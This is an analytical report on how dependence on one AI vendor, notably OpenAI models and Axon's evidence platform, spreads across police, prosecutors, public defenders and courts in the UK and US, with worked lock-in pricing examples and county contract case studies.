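# Single-vendor dependence: one company's AI models across police, prosecution, public defence and the courts

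## What it means for one company's models to staff an institution

Single-vendor dependence means that several offices of one institution cannot do their work without the same company's AI models or platform. Public bodies have long relied on single suppliers for things like payroll and email, mostly without much harm. Criminal justice is different because its offices exist partly to find fault with one another's work. If one company's models draft the police report, sort the evidence for both sides and summarise the arguments for the judge, a mistake those models are prone to can get past every stage where someone should have caught it.

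### Who checks whom

The police gather evidence and write an account of what happened. A prosecutor decides whether that account will support a charge, and should stop a case that rests on a shaky identification or an unlawful search. The public defender, a lawyer or office that the state pays to defend people who cannot afford a lawyer, searches the same file for what the police and the prosecutor missed. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of US public defence and heard that police reports help a defender find the relevant part of a recording but may be incomplete or slanted. Much of the defender's work is therefore comparison, and someone has to watch the recording as well as read the report. The judge then decides which evidence the court may hear and tests the legal arguments of both sides.

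Appeal courts exist to correct judges' mistakes. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence or left part of a case undecided (Feiner, *All rise for JudgeGPT*, 2026). Inspectors look at whole offices instead of single cases. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service Inspectorate (HMCPSI) examines the quality of prosecutors' legal decisions. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), it has also begun to inspect the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends suspected miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts.

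The value of these checks depends on their independence. A check is independent if its chance of catching an error does not depend on what caused the error. Human offices are only partly independent in this sense. Prosecutors and judges often come from the same law schools, defenders start from a file that the police compiled, and in a small county they all know one another. Still, a defender who watches the recording can catch an error that came from the officer's faulty memory.

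Friedland's *What Happens to Democracy When AI Makes the Decisions?* describes a related argument by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma about people's ability to refuse. Sharma points to the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration sent out 490,000 notices ending disability benefits. State administrators resisted so strongly that 23 governors declared a moratorium, and Congress eventually stepped in. Sharma fears that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would remove this resistance because developers train them to give users what they want. She says she does not yet know how to design a system that objects at the right moments. Her worry applies to AI from any vendor, but relying on a single vendor would also remove the differences between the offices.

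### What staffing covers

In this report, an office is staffed by AI when models do work that would otherwise require employees and the office could no longer get through its cases without the models. A clerk using a chatbot to tidy a letter does not meet this definition.

The obvious use of a model in policing is to draft an officer's report from body camera audio. Officers also use general assistants, sometimes badly. Coast FM's *Magistrates and judges to use more AI, says Lammy* cites Sky News findings that false output from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, contributed to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans attending a match against Aston Villa, and that at least 21 police forces kept using the tool.

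The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales has tried something more modest with its *Correspondence Drafting Tool*. According to the government's transparency record, the tool fills in a draft letter with details from the case management system, and staff then amend and approve it.

Defenders mostly want help sorting evidence. One told Cheong and colleagues about prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, perhaps 10 of which have nothing to do with the crime. Another wanted a tool to find the moment when an officer reads a suspect his rights.

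AI's work for judges includes summaries, chronologies and drafts. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for the first drafts of some orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote and released a 130-page set of findings himself before having an AI tool draft findings of fact in the same case. From that one case, he estimates that with such tools the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of ten.

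Systems that recommend or make the decision itself are rarer. Some US courts have long used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Friedland reports that Wisconsin's contract prevents the state from seeing the computations behind the scores. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that McCormack now leads, has gone further with its AI Arbitrator, which runs on OpenAI's models. In the procedure Feiner describes, the two sides submit their documents, and the system summarises them, lists the claims and builds a timeline. Both sides can correct the result. A human arbitrator then edits or approves each issue, the system analyses the issues and drafts an award with reasons, and the arbitrator revises and signs it. For now the association offers this only in construction disputes decided on documents alone, and McCormack thinks criminal cases should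 always stay in public courthouses.

These tasks overlap. A defender who skips ten hours of video because a tool marked them irrelevant is relying on the tool to determine what the defence will know. The usual reply is that a person reviews the output, and all the defenders in Cheong and colleagues' study insisted on that. Such review is largely untested under time pressure. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review of civil, family and administrative justice in the UK, found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether human oversight worked in practice.

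### Product, model and cloud

An office can depend on a company at three layers. The top layer is the product that the office buys and its staff use. The product runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products use, often from different sellers. The bottom layer is the cloud, the rented data centres that host both.

The AI that drafts prosecutors' letters could fairly be attributed to any of three companies. NTT Data, an IT contractor, developed the tool with the Crown Prosecution Service. The tool uses GPT-4, which Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence* attributes to Microsoft and MLex's *OpenAI tool used to draft UK criminal prosecutions correspondence* (2025) attributes to OpenAI. Both attributions are reasonable, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Microsoft sells access to it.

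Offices with different product vendors may therefore share a model without knowing it. Sargeant notes that OpenAI's GPT models underpin both ChatGPT and Copilot. According to Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, uses the GPT-5 family for its AI features. Westlaw also offers lawyers the same analysis of both sides' briefs that judges can see. So a police officer on Copilot, a defence lawyer on ChatGPT and a judge on Westlaw would be using products from three sellers, quite possibly all built on one company's models. Anthropic's Claude has similarly reached government users inside other firms' products.

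The degree of sharing varies. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, are different generations of model from the same company. Products built on the same model can also behave differently, because each seller adds its own instructions and may connect the model to its own documents. Answers may then draw on a database of case law, for example, instead of the model's general training. For this reason, Sargeant warns against treating tools built on the same model as equally suited to legal work. A shared model is a reason to suspect shared mistakes, but only testing can show how far the tools' mistakes actually overlap.

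It can be difficult even to find out which model an office uses. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in or next to the UK justice system and could find the type of model for only 13. Eleven of those run on proprietary general-purpose models such as GPT, and two on open-source ones. The other 32 could raise or lower the proprietary share. Only three of the 45 tools are for criminal law, although 12 serve courts and tribunals. Elsewhere in government, the Cabinet Office, the UK's central department, disclosed in response to an information request that 10 of its 11 AI tools use US firms' models. That is dependence on one country's industry, which is looser than dependence on one company.

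Concentration is easiest to see in the cloud. The Next Web (2026) reports that some 95% of UK central and local public bodies spent money with the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, and that the share rises to 99% when software running on those companies' platforms is included. These figures cover several suppliers and all kinds of computing, most of it unrelated to AI. A cloud failure can stop work at offices that use different AI models, but sharing a cloud, unlike sharing a model, does not cause those offices' AI to make the same mistakes. A buyer can avoid the cloud by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, on its own machines.

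### How far use has gone

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in their study population, and 112 answered. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The 61.6% figure is uncertain because, when asked later about particular tasks, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including fifteen judges who had just reported using some tool. Legal research was the most common task, at 30%. Two judges out of 110 said they used AI to "make decisions", and five said they used it to inform decisions.

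The survey had a response rate of 22%, so judges with strong views for or against AI may be over-represented. Rodriguez, the judge who ran the drafting experiment, co-authored the survey. Judges' use of AI has probably grown since it was conducted. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts study in which every judge used generative AI, but the researchers had selected early adopters, so this higher figure is weak evidence about judges in general.

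The judges' choice of tools matters as much to the question of dependence as the totals do. Of the respondents, 38.4% used Westlaw's AI research, 28.6% used ChatGPT, and about 15% each used Copilot and Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Copilot run on OpenAI's models, according to Sargeant, and Westlaw does too if Advocate is right.

Daniel Ho of Stanford and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow there, reviewed how courts use AI. According to Feiner's summary, court staff use it to classify filings, answer routine questions and watch social media for threats to judges. Judges and their clerks use it to put events in order and search exhibits. They also use it for work that Ho and Lyng-Olsen consider riskier, such as translation, predicting case outcomes and interpreting the law. The review shows that some courts use AI for more than office chores, but it did not measure how many do or how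 often.

Public defenders seem to be further behind. Of the 17 people whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed between March 2025 and March 2026, 59% had not used AI professionally, and three said that their offices used commercial tools to review evidence. The sample is too small to represent the profession. The obstacles interviewees described were cost, confidentiality, office rules and disappointing output. Some prosecutors release sensitive files only on condition that the defence keeps them out of AI systems, which rules out even AI transcription. One interviewee's office had told its lawyers to avoid AI outside Lexis or Westlaw, which steers them towards the product that federal judges use most.

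### Which institutions come closest

No justice system is yet staffed throughout by one company's models. Most offices use AI for parts of the work, many of their staff rarely use it, and people still make the decisions.

England and Wales has probably come closest to using one company's AI across the justice system, through Microsoft's products and the OpenAI models within them. Judges have had Copilot Chat since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that he had used it, according to Sargeant. He used it to summarise the parties' documents and did the evaluation himself. All Ministry of Justice staff also have Copilot Chat, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, and many police forces use Copilot. The link to prosecutors is weaker. Their letter tool had about 30 users in its pilot and was not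 used to make decisions, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Microsoft Co-Pilot* (2025), a notice of a planned purchase, is evidence only of interest. Most defence lawyers work in private practice and choose their own software, so the defence is largely outside the arrangement.

Having Copilot on a computer is also very different from being unable to work without it, but use may deepen. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* describes government plans for AI pilots for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts. The Law Gazette reported in June 2026 that the government also plans Crown Court trials of assistants for research and case analysis. Whether these add to the reliance on Microsoft and OpenAI depends on whose models the ministry picks.

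In the United States, the common supplier is more likely to be a product vendor than a model developer. Examples are Thomson Reuters in legal research and Axon, which makes body cameras and police software and has contracts with opposing offices. The AI Arbitrator is the nearest case in terms of how much of the work the models do, since one company's models do most of it up to the signature. It covers a small, voluntary part of private dispute resolution, with no police or prosecutor, and the only checks before an award is issued are the human arbitrator and the parties' own corrections.

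## How a public body becomes unable to change its AI supplier

Vendor lock-in occurs when the cost of switching to another AI supplier outweighs the gain, so a public office stays with a supplier it might no longer choose. The switching cost is everything the office must spend or lose in the move, including staff time and the work that goes wrong during the change. Lock-in can occur even if no contract forbids the move, because this cost can build up through ordinary use before anyone has decided to depend on the product.

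### What a move costs

The most visible cost is the exit fee. Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. *Cloud Computing* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that these fees were small at the US Defense Department. One Air Force programme spent around 1% of its cloud fees on them in 2022, and officials elsewhere in the department put the share below 1%. GAO judged the Air Force figure reliable but could not check the other estimates, because officials had no documents to support them. The department also had no way to track exit fees across all its contracts. It had negotiated discounts of 35% to 100% on them in a new contract with four providers, but even list prices are modest. Microsoft charged two cents per gigabyte in 2023 to move data between its own North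 American regions, or about $20,000 per petabyte. Exit fees could take up a larger share of a police force's cloud spending, because its data is mostly video.

Converting data for use in another product is often more work than moving it. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) describes how military AI projects fit their training data, and the steps that prepare it, to one vendor's formats. A buyer who leaves has to extract and convert all of it. Licence terms can also make leaving more expensive. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) cites defence officials who described vendors that charged extra to run their software on another company's cloud, or that required a particular cloud. Four of the six projects in that audit reported no such effect.

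Integrations are the links between a vendor's product and the buyer's other systems. Any replacement for the Crown Prosecution Service's letter tool, for instance, would need its own link to the case management system. The officials GAO interviewed about exit fees thought that reliance on services only one provider offers and a shortage of staff with the right skills were more likely than the fees to keep a customer from switching.

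AI adds a newer obstacle to changing supplier. Staff write prompts, the instructions they give a model, and adjust them until the output suits the office's forms and rules. They may also build agents for longer tasks. A different model can respond differently to the same instructions, so the office has to test them again. InnovateUS's *How Governments Are Buying AI Now*, a training session for officials, lists agents, stored memory and workflows that cannot move to another product among the risks of buying AI. The amount of retesting probably varies a great deal. A prompt for routine letters might need an afternoon's checking, while an agent that sorts evidence might need a full pilot.

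Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks habit matters more than technology. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes her telling a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. Bright and colleagues add that users learn a model's quirks and how far to trust it, and that this trust does not transfer easily to a new system. In a justice office, knowing where a tool tends to go wrong is also a safeguard, because it helps a lawyer decide what to check. Staff may keep using a tool after it is withdrawn. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

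Security approvals limit which suppliers a buyer can switch to. US federal agencies look for cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the government's security review. According to TechSpot, Google's Gemini was the first AI assistant to gain approval at the programme's High level. If an agency requires that level, a rival without it cannot win the work. Once the rival is approved, this obstacle shrinks for every agency.

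Contract length determines how often a buyer can change supplier. Some government AI contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Bright and colleagues put military purchasing timelines at two to five years, while AI development cycles last months. An office may therefore have to keep using a model for years after competitors have overtaken it.

### When leaving pays

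A buyer that cares only about money switches if the savings over the contract exceed the switching cost. Suppose a rival offers to do an office's AI work for $8 million a year on a three-year contract, and moving would cost $7 million. The rival's fees come to $24 million, so leaving costs $31 million in all. The incumbent, the company already in place, can keep the customer by charging up to the same $31 million over three years, or about $10.33 million a year. In general:

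*Incumbent's highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years in the contract)*

The incumbent can therefore charge $2.33 million a year more than the rival for a product that is no better. Over three years the extra comes to $7 million, which equals the switching cost. A company that expects to collect this money later can give away up to $7 million in free use, installation or training at the start. If $8 million a year covers its costs, and ignoring interest, it ends up no worse off than if it had charged $8 million throughout. A very low first price can be an ordinary investment that the company expects to recover by charging the customer more later.

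The buyer does not necessarily lose from this, because vendors competing for a new customer may hand over most of the $7 million in advance. But the officials who benefit from the free year may not be the ones who have to find the money in year four. And if moving still costs $7 million when the contract ends, the incumbent can charge the same premium again at the next renewal.

The ceiling on the incumbent's price depends on how far ahead the buyer looks. An official who has to justify the move from a single year's budget would accept a price of up to $15 million. A rival can lower the ceiling by paying part of the moving cost. If the rival contributes $3 million, the incumbent can charge only $9.33 million. Google's 71% discount on its office software for US agencies, which TechSpot reported as a move to undercut Microsoft, works in a similar way. Buyers also have to rely on their own estimate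 of the switching cost, and one that overestimates it will accept a premium it could have avoided.

### What became of the one-dollar deals

Through its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software prices for all federal agencies. In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could have OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1. Google offered Gemini at 47 cents per agency. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025), published that August, warned that the government could come to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to FedScoop, agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, though that figure does not measure regular use.

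GSA says the AI deals saved $1.4 billion across about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If GSA measured this against list prices, the figure is roughly the vendors' total discount.

The introductory prices have since diverged. OpenAI's ended on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay half the normal rate for what they use, with no platform fee or minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). GSA describes this as a 27-month offer. Anthropic's $1 price lasted a month longer, and a 40% discount on usage then replaced it, which GSA lists as running until January 2029. Most accounts give the $1 price as per agency, but Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, gives it as per user. Google has not raised its price and has extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again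 extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The government's own AI platform, USAi, was free at first but now charges agencies (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

These prices alone do not show lock-in. One dollar could hardly have covered the cost of the service, so the price would probably have risen even if every agency could have switched suppliers immediately. Lock-in would appear as a price above what a comparable rival charges, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both still offering discounts. Agencies can also choose between several suppliers in the same programme. The new OpenAI and Anthropic offers have no minimum spend, so their long terms fix the discount without committing agencies to buy anything.

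Agencies nevertheless entered the deals with little protection. A month before the offers expired, few renewal terms were public. The only one on the distributor's page for Gemini was that customers would have to renew at a price per user. Ask Sage, a competing supplier, had already protested that the deals gave no clear price for later years, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base their new prices on usage during the cheap period, and he welcomed the transparency. The same usage records could help a vendor identify the customers who would find it hardest to leave.

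The new prices also make it harder for an agency to work out what it would save by switching to a rival, because it can't easily forecast its own bill. Vendors now charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that buyers struggle to predict such bills because vendors are not open about how they count and charge for tokens.

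The US health department shows clearer signs of dependence. It rolled out Claude to its workforce in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that ten months later the department announced it would keep Claude through an interim award without competition. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Tillipman told Alder that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. The department also plans a competition with several winners, so the interim award may not last long.

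The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across government. This shows that an agency can begin to change models. But the ban required the move whatever it cost, so the case is little evidence of whether the agency would have switched to save money.

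OneGov matters to the justice system because it now extends beyond federal agencies. State and local governments, which employ most American police officers, prosecutors and public defenders, can also use the new OpenAI and Anthropic offers. The prosecutor's and public defender's offices in one county could each take the same discount on the same company's models without discussing it.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

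Microsoft made a similar offer before the AI deals. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies to help strengthen the government's defences. ProPublica reports that Microsoft gave federal customers its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The tools were part of the G5 licence, which retails for nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many employees then had. Agencies had resisted G5 for years because of its price and because other vendors already supplied some of the same protection.

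Consultants were central to Microsoft's plan. The company had recently offered a free trial of a single auditing tool, but fewer agencies had taken it up than it wanted. This time its consultants would install the software and train agency staff, which former salespeople said would make the upgrades "sticky". The licence was free at first, but the installation and training made it expensive to leave. Salespeople also told agencies they could save money by dropping rival security products as redundant. An agency that did so would have to replace those products before it could stop using Microsoft's. When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began to pay.

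ProPublica's account of Microsoft's motives rests largely on eight former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. They said the aim was lock-in, and three people said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would end up paying. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, replied that the company was answering an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other vendors and that nothing guaranteed they would buy. Both accounts could be true. G5 includes tools that G3 lacks, and some agencies may have found them worth the money, so the 60% difference doesn't measure lock-in. A fair measure would compare Microsoft's price with what its rivals would have charged for the same protection.

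Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, treats the Microsoft offer as a warning about the OneGov deals. The comparison works well for pricing but less well for competition, because Microsoft was extending products that agencies already used every day, whereas OneGov gave agencies cheap access to several competing models at once.

### The agriculture department's $112 million

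Writers on lock-in often cite a much larger sum. NetChoice (2023), an industry group, says the US government spent $112 million more on Microsoft Office than Google Workspace would have cost, to avoid the perceived costs of switching. Bright and colleagues give the same figure for the agriculture department and credit it to GAO.

The $112 million figure does not appear in GAO's public decision, *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021). GAO removed the order's estimated value before publication and disclosed only that it exceeded $25 million. The decision also concerns a planned purchase, not money already spent. Westwind, a small business offering Google Workspace, had complained that the department would accept only Microsoft products. GAO agreed and recommended that the department either justify the restriction properly or open the order to competition. Without a better source, the $112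 million is best treated as an industry group's claim.

The decision shows how a large buyer thinks about changing supplier. The department had about 122,500 users and 7,500 field offices, and more than 96% of its systems ran Windows. Programmes such as school lunches and wildfire management had connected their own systems to Microsoft's software. The department estimated that a move would take at least three years in normal conditions and four with so many staff working from home. Yet it issued the request on 24 August 2021, and its licences expired on 30 September. By its own estimate, it needed to start moving at least three years before that expiry date, so by August the timing alone gave Microsoft an advantage.

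The estimate may have been too high. It included reinstalling the software on every server, a job for hundreds of technical staff. Westwind answered that the department could keep Windows and leave its servers unchanged, because Google Workspace runs in a web browser. GAO noted that the department had not based this research on Google Workspace.

Departments of this kind can change supplier. The US Department of the Interior moved 84,500 employees from Google's applications back to Microsoft's under a $94 million contract, seven years after choosing Google, according to Windows Report's *US Department of Interior moves 84K employees from Google apps*. The return was probably easier than the agriculture department's move would have been, because many office workers already know Microsoft's programs.

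### Whether models are easier to swap

It is reasonable to think that AI models will be easier to replace than older software was. Most take in text and return text, and other programs call them through similar interfaces. Bright and colleagues recommend placing a common layer between an office's systems and the models, with a small adapter for each vendor, so that the office can change models without changing the rest of the system. They cite the Pentagon's AI office, which has run data systems that work across vendors. That example shows that data can move between platforms, but getting two models to do a task equally well is harder. Tillipman worries about habit but accepts that the OneGov deals may not create traditional technical lock-in to one product.

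Similar interfaces remove much of the cost of rewriting software, and pricing by use removes the penalty for leaving a contract early. The office still has to retest its prompts and agents, rebuild stored projects and retrain its staff. It may also have to wait for a security approval and a new purchase. If these savings cut $4 million from the $7 million in the earlier example, the incumbent's ceiling would fall from $10.33 million to $9 million a year.

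An office can change its AI model without replacing the rest of its software only if it controls the choice of model. A police force that builds its own tool can send its requests to another company's model, but a force that buys a finished report-writing product usually has to use the model the seller picked, and changing that model means replacing the whole product.

Falling prices reduce what the office pays, but not the premium the incumbent can charge over a rival. If the rival's price halves to $4 million a year while moving still costs $7 million, the incumbent's ceiling drops to $6.33 million. The premium is still $2.33 million a year, but it has grown from 29% of the rival's price to 58%. Lower prices also make it harder to recover the cost of moving. Once the incumbent charges less than $2.33 million a year, even a free rival could not save the office $7 million in three years.

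An office in that position would need a reason other than price to change supplier. A public defender, for example, might want a model from a different company than the prosecutor's, because it may make different mistakes. The defender's office would have to pay the full cost of switching and might save nothing afterward.

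## How the police's choice of platform binds prosecutors and defenders

A public defender who wants a different supplier from the prosecutor's may find that the police have already made the choice. The police record much of the video in a criminal case, and they choose the digital evidence platform, the online system where they store recordings and files and share them with prosecutors and defenders. Both sides then need access to that platform. An office's switching costs usually come from its own use of a product, but here the police force's purchase creates costs that two other offices pay from their own budgets.

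Axon, the body camera maker, sells to all three.

### From the camera to the defender's summary

An officer stops and searches a car while her body camera records. At the end of her shift, she puts the camera in an Axon dock, which uploads the video to Axon Evidence, the company's storage service at Evidence.com. Federal judge Robert Kirsch (2025) recounts in *In re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation* that three local governments allege Axon's cameras work only with Axon's storage. If so, a police force that buys the cameras must also buy the storage.

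The officer can then use Draft One, Axon's report-writing product, to write a first version of her report. A July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used police records and Axon's manuals and found that Draft One runs on a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the audio. If nobody mentions the knife on the back seat, the model has no basis for including it. The draft contains bracketed gaps for such details, which the officer can fill in or delete. She then signs a statement that she has reviewed the text and pastes it into the force's records system.

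The police then share the recording with the prosecutor's Axon account. The prosecutor can get an automatic transcript and use Brief One, Axon's tool for summarising evidence. When the public defender receives the material, she may open it on the same platform and use Brief One under her own licence. She could then be reading a police report, a transcript and a summary all produced by one company's software.

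Daniel Clark, a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, points out that AI searching a recording for the word "gun" might pick up someone saying "gum" (Bartholomew, 2026, *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools*). If an officer missed that mistake in a draft report, a summary prepared for the prosecution or the defence could copy it from the report, even if the summarising tool had transcribed the recording correctly. A lawyer who compared the summary with the report would see no discrepancy and would have to listen to the recording to find the error.

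An office can have these products under contract without using them. The sheriff's office in Clackamas County, Oregon, has Draft One in its contract but told Bartholomew in April 2026 that it was not using the product.

### The public defender in Stanislaus County

In May 2025 the public defender of Stanislaus County, California, asked the county's board to approve a five-year agreement with Axon. The board paper, *Approval to Enter Into a Five-Year Agreement with Axon* (2025), describes Axon's Evidence.com as the only way to reach the digital evidence that local police upload. The county's purchasing office approved Axon as a sole source for the defender, which means a supplier chosen without competition, usually because the buyer believes no other can do the work. The county had already treated Axon as the sole source of similar services for the district attorney, its chief prosecutor,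 under an agreement from June 2023.

The public defender's office had been paying Axon $7,200 a year for storage. That contract lapsed in September 2024, and Axon no longer offered the service. Axon kept the office connected but required a new contract by 30 June 2025. The new agreement costs $104,220 in the first year and $126,948 in each of the next four, or $612,012 in all, with an option to renew for five more years. If the county could not find new money, the office would have to cover the cost from savings elsewhere in its budget.

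These prices are not directly comparable because the new agreement covers more staff and includes many more features. It provides 71 licences, enough for all staff, with unlimited storage, automatic transcription, redaction tools, playback from several cameras at once and Brief One. For the months between contracts, Axon billed the office for nine licences, seven at $15 a month each and two at between $40 and $45 each. Each new licence costs $149 a month for most of the term. The office is therefore buying nearly eight times as many licences, at roughly three to ten times the monthly price per licence.

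Axon says the items in the package would cost $1.08 million if bought separately, and counts $468,349 of the difference as a saving. That comparison is useful only to an office that wanted most of the items. An office that mainly needed to open police video would care more about the price of basic access. At the old rate of $15 a month, 71 basic licences would have cost $12,780 a year, about a tenth of the new annual price.

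The claim that Evidence.com is the "only solution" is about how the county's police share their files. Customers can download recordings, so the defender could in principle review them with another company's AI. But the defender's office would still need an Axon account to get the recordings, and would be paying for two sets of tools.

Axon appears to have designed the package for prosecutors. Each of the defender's 71 bundles includes a licence called "Pro for Prosecutor". The feature list also includes compliance with *Brady*, which is of little use to a defender because the rule requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence favourable to the accused.

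Leaving Axon would also take some work. Once the agreement ends, the office has 90 days in which it can use the service only to download its content. After that, Axon deletes the content unless the law forbids it. Axon charges for extra help with a transfer and does not guarantee that another system will be able to read the files. The police would still have the original recordings in their own account, but the defender's own clips and transcripts might be lost if nobody exported them in time.

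The agreement also enrols the office by default in a programme that lets Axon use extracts from customers' content to develop its products. Axon promises to make reasonable efforts to remove anything that could identify a person, and customers can withdraw at any time. A public defender has more reason than most customers to check this setting, because her account may hold material about her clients that the prosecution has never seen.

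### The sheriff's contract as a reason to buy

In Clackamas County, the prosecutor's office gave the sheriff's choice of supplier as a reason for its own. In *Approval of a Contract with Axon Enterprise*, District Attorney John Wentworth (2026) asked the county to extend and upgrade his office's contract for $1,946,228.06 over ten years. In a one-paragraph summary, he mentioned better tools for analysing evidence and preparing for trial, then noted that most of the office's evidence came from the sheriff, who already had an updated Axon contract.

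Wentworth had made almost the same argument for the office's first Axon contract, which the board approved in March 2023 for $650,190 over five years. He said his whole office needed that software to receive, store and review evidence from every police agency. By that account, the office already depended on the platform before it bought the new AI tools. The average annual cost has since risen from about $130,000 to $195,000, although the later contract covers more.

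The commissioners approved the new contract by four votes to none on 9 April 2026. The minutes in Clackamas County's *Business Meeting* (2026) show that it passed on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that a board approves in one motion without discussing each one. The motion also covered road paint and a pharmacy lease. Any commissioner could have asked to consider the contract separately, but none did. The district attorney's office had not answered Bartholomew's questions about how the new AI differed from what the office already had.

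Clackamas's contract runs until July 2036, but the county can end it for any reason with 30 days' notice, whereas the Stanislaus defender can leave early only if Axon fails to correct a breach or the county does not provide the money. Yet the Clackamas prosecutor would gain little from leaving unless the sheriff, whose recordings arrive through Axon, left at the same time or agreed to send the evidence some other way.

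Axon's storage terms strengthen this pull. Under the Stanislaus agreement, an office can store unlimited footage from Axon devices if another agency shares it through Axon's platform. An office without an unlimited plan may have to pay to store other kinds of data. Axon therefore becomes a better deal for a prosecutor with each local police force that joins. Axon tells shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that every new customer makes the whole platform more valuable. That is probably true for users as well, since a prosecutor's job is easier with one evidence account than with five.

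AI is now a substantial part of Axon's sales. According to Morningstar's *The maker of Taser stun guns says it's becoming an AI company*, Axon attributed $750 million of its $7.4 billion in 2025 bookings to its AI plan. Axon (2026) told investors in May that it had added new skills to its AI assistant and was expanding into justice and corrections.

County boards can still refuse a vendor's contract. Supervisors in Pima County, Arizona, turned down a $45 million Axon contract over concerns about AI, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Pima County rejects $45M Axon contract over AI concerns*. One resident had urged them to put such large contracts out to bid. A board has the most freedom to refuse when the police first choose a platform, because refusing a public defender's later contract could leave the defender without the evidence.

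### What Draft One keeps

EFF found in 2025 that Draft One does not save its first draft or any later version, so the draft is gone once the officer has copied the text and closed the window. If she files her report in Axon's records system, that system stores the finished version. Axon also logs when an officer requested a draft and when she signed the statement that she had reviewed it, but not which sentences the model wrote.

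Axon chose not to have Draft One save its drafts. Its product manager for generative AI explained in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft. EFF objected that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with the officer's changes. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer can be asked what she meant by her own wording but cannot explain why the model produced its wording. Without the draft, she may not even remember which wording came from the model.

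The loss matters to defenders because they often have to test an officer's account in court. If a report mentions a threatening gesture by the suspect, either the officer added it or the model inferred it from what people said, because Draft One does not process the video. A defender can ask an officer who added the gesture what she saw, but if the model inferred it, the officer may have signed a statement about something she never noticed. In another example, from EFF, a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening and the report treats it as agreement. The original draft would also show whether the officer had corrected any of the model's other mistakes, which would help a court judge how carefully she had read it.

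The recording still exists, so a defender with enough time can check most of what people said. It is less useful for checking events outside the camera's view or beyond the microphone's range, for which the officer's report may be the only account.

A defender may not know that an officer used Draft One. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list its Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which requires a disclosure in every such report, used a keyword search to find more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Frederick, Colorado, were struggling to find theirs when an Axon representative revealed that the company tracked them internally. The representative then exported the data. Axon had also told that department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting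 unread drafts.

### Refusals and new laws

Police also depend on prosecutors, who decide which reports they will accept. In 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, whose area includes Seattle, told local police that it would not take reports written with AI. In the memo, which Bartholomew quotes, Clark complained of errors "both large and small" in Draft One. Clark also objected that the product did not track its error rate or how many mistakes an officer had fixed in earlier drafts. Without those figures, prosecutors could not tell whether officers were catching the errors.

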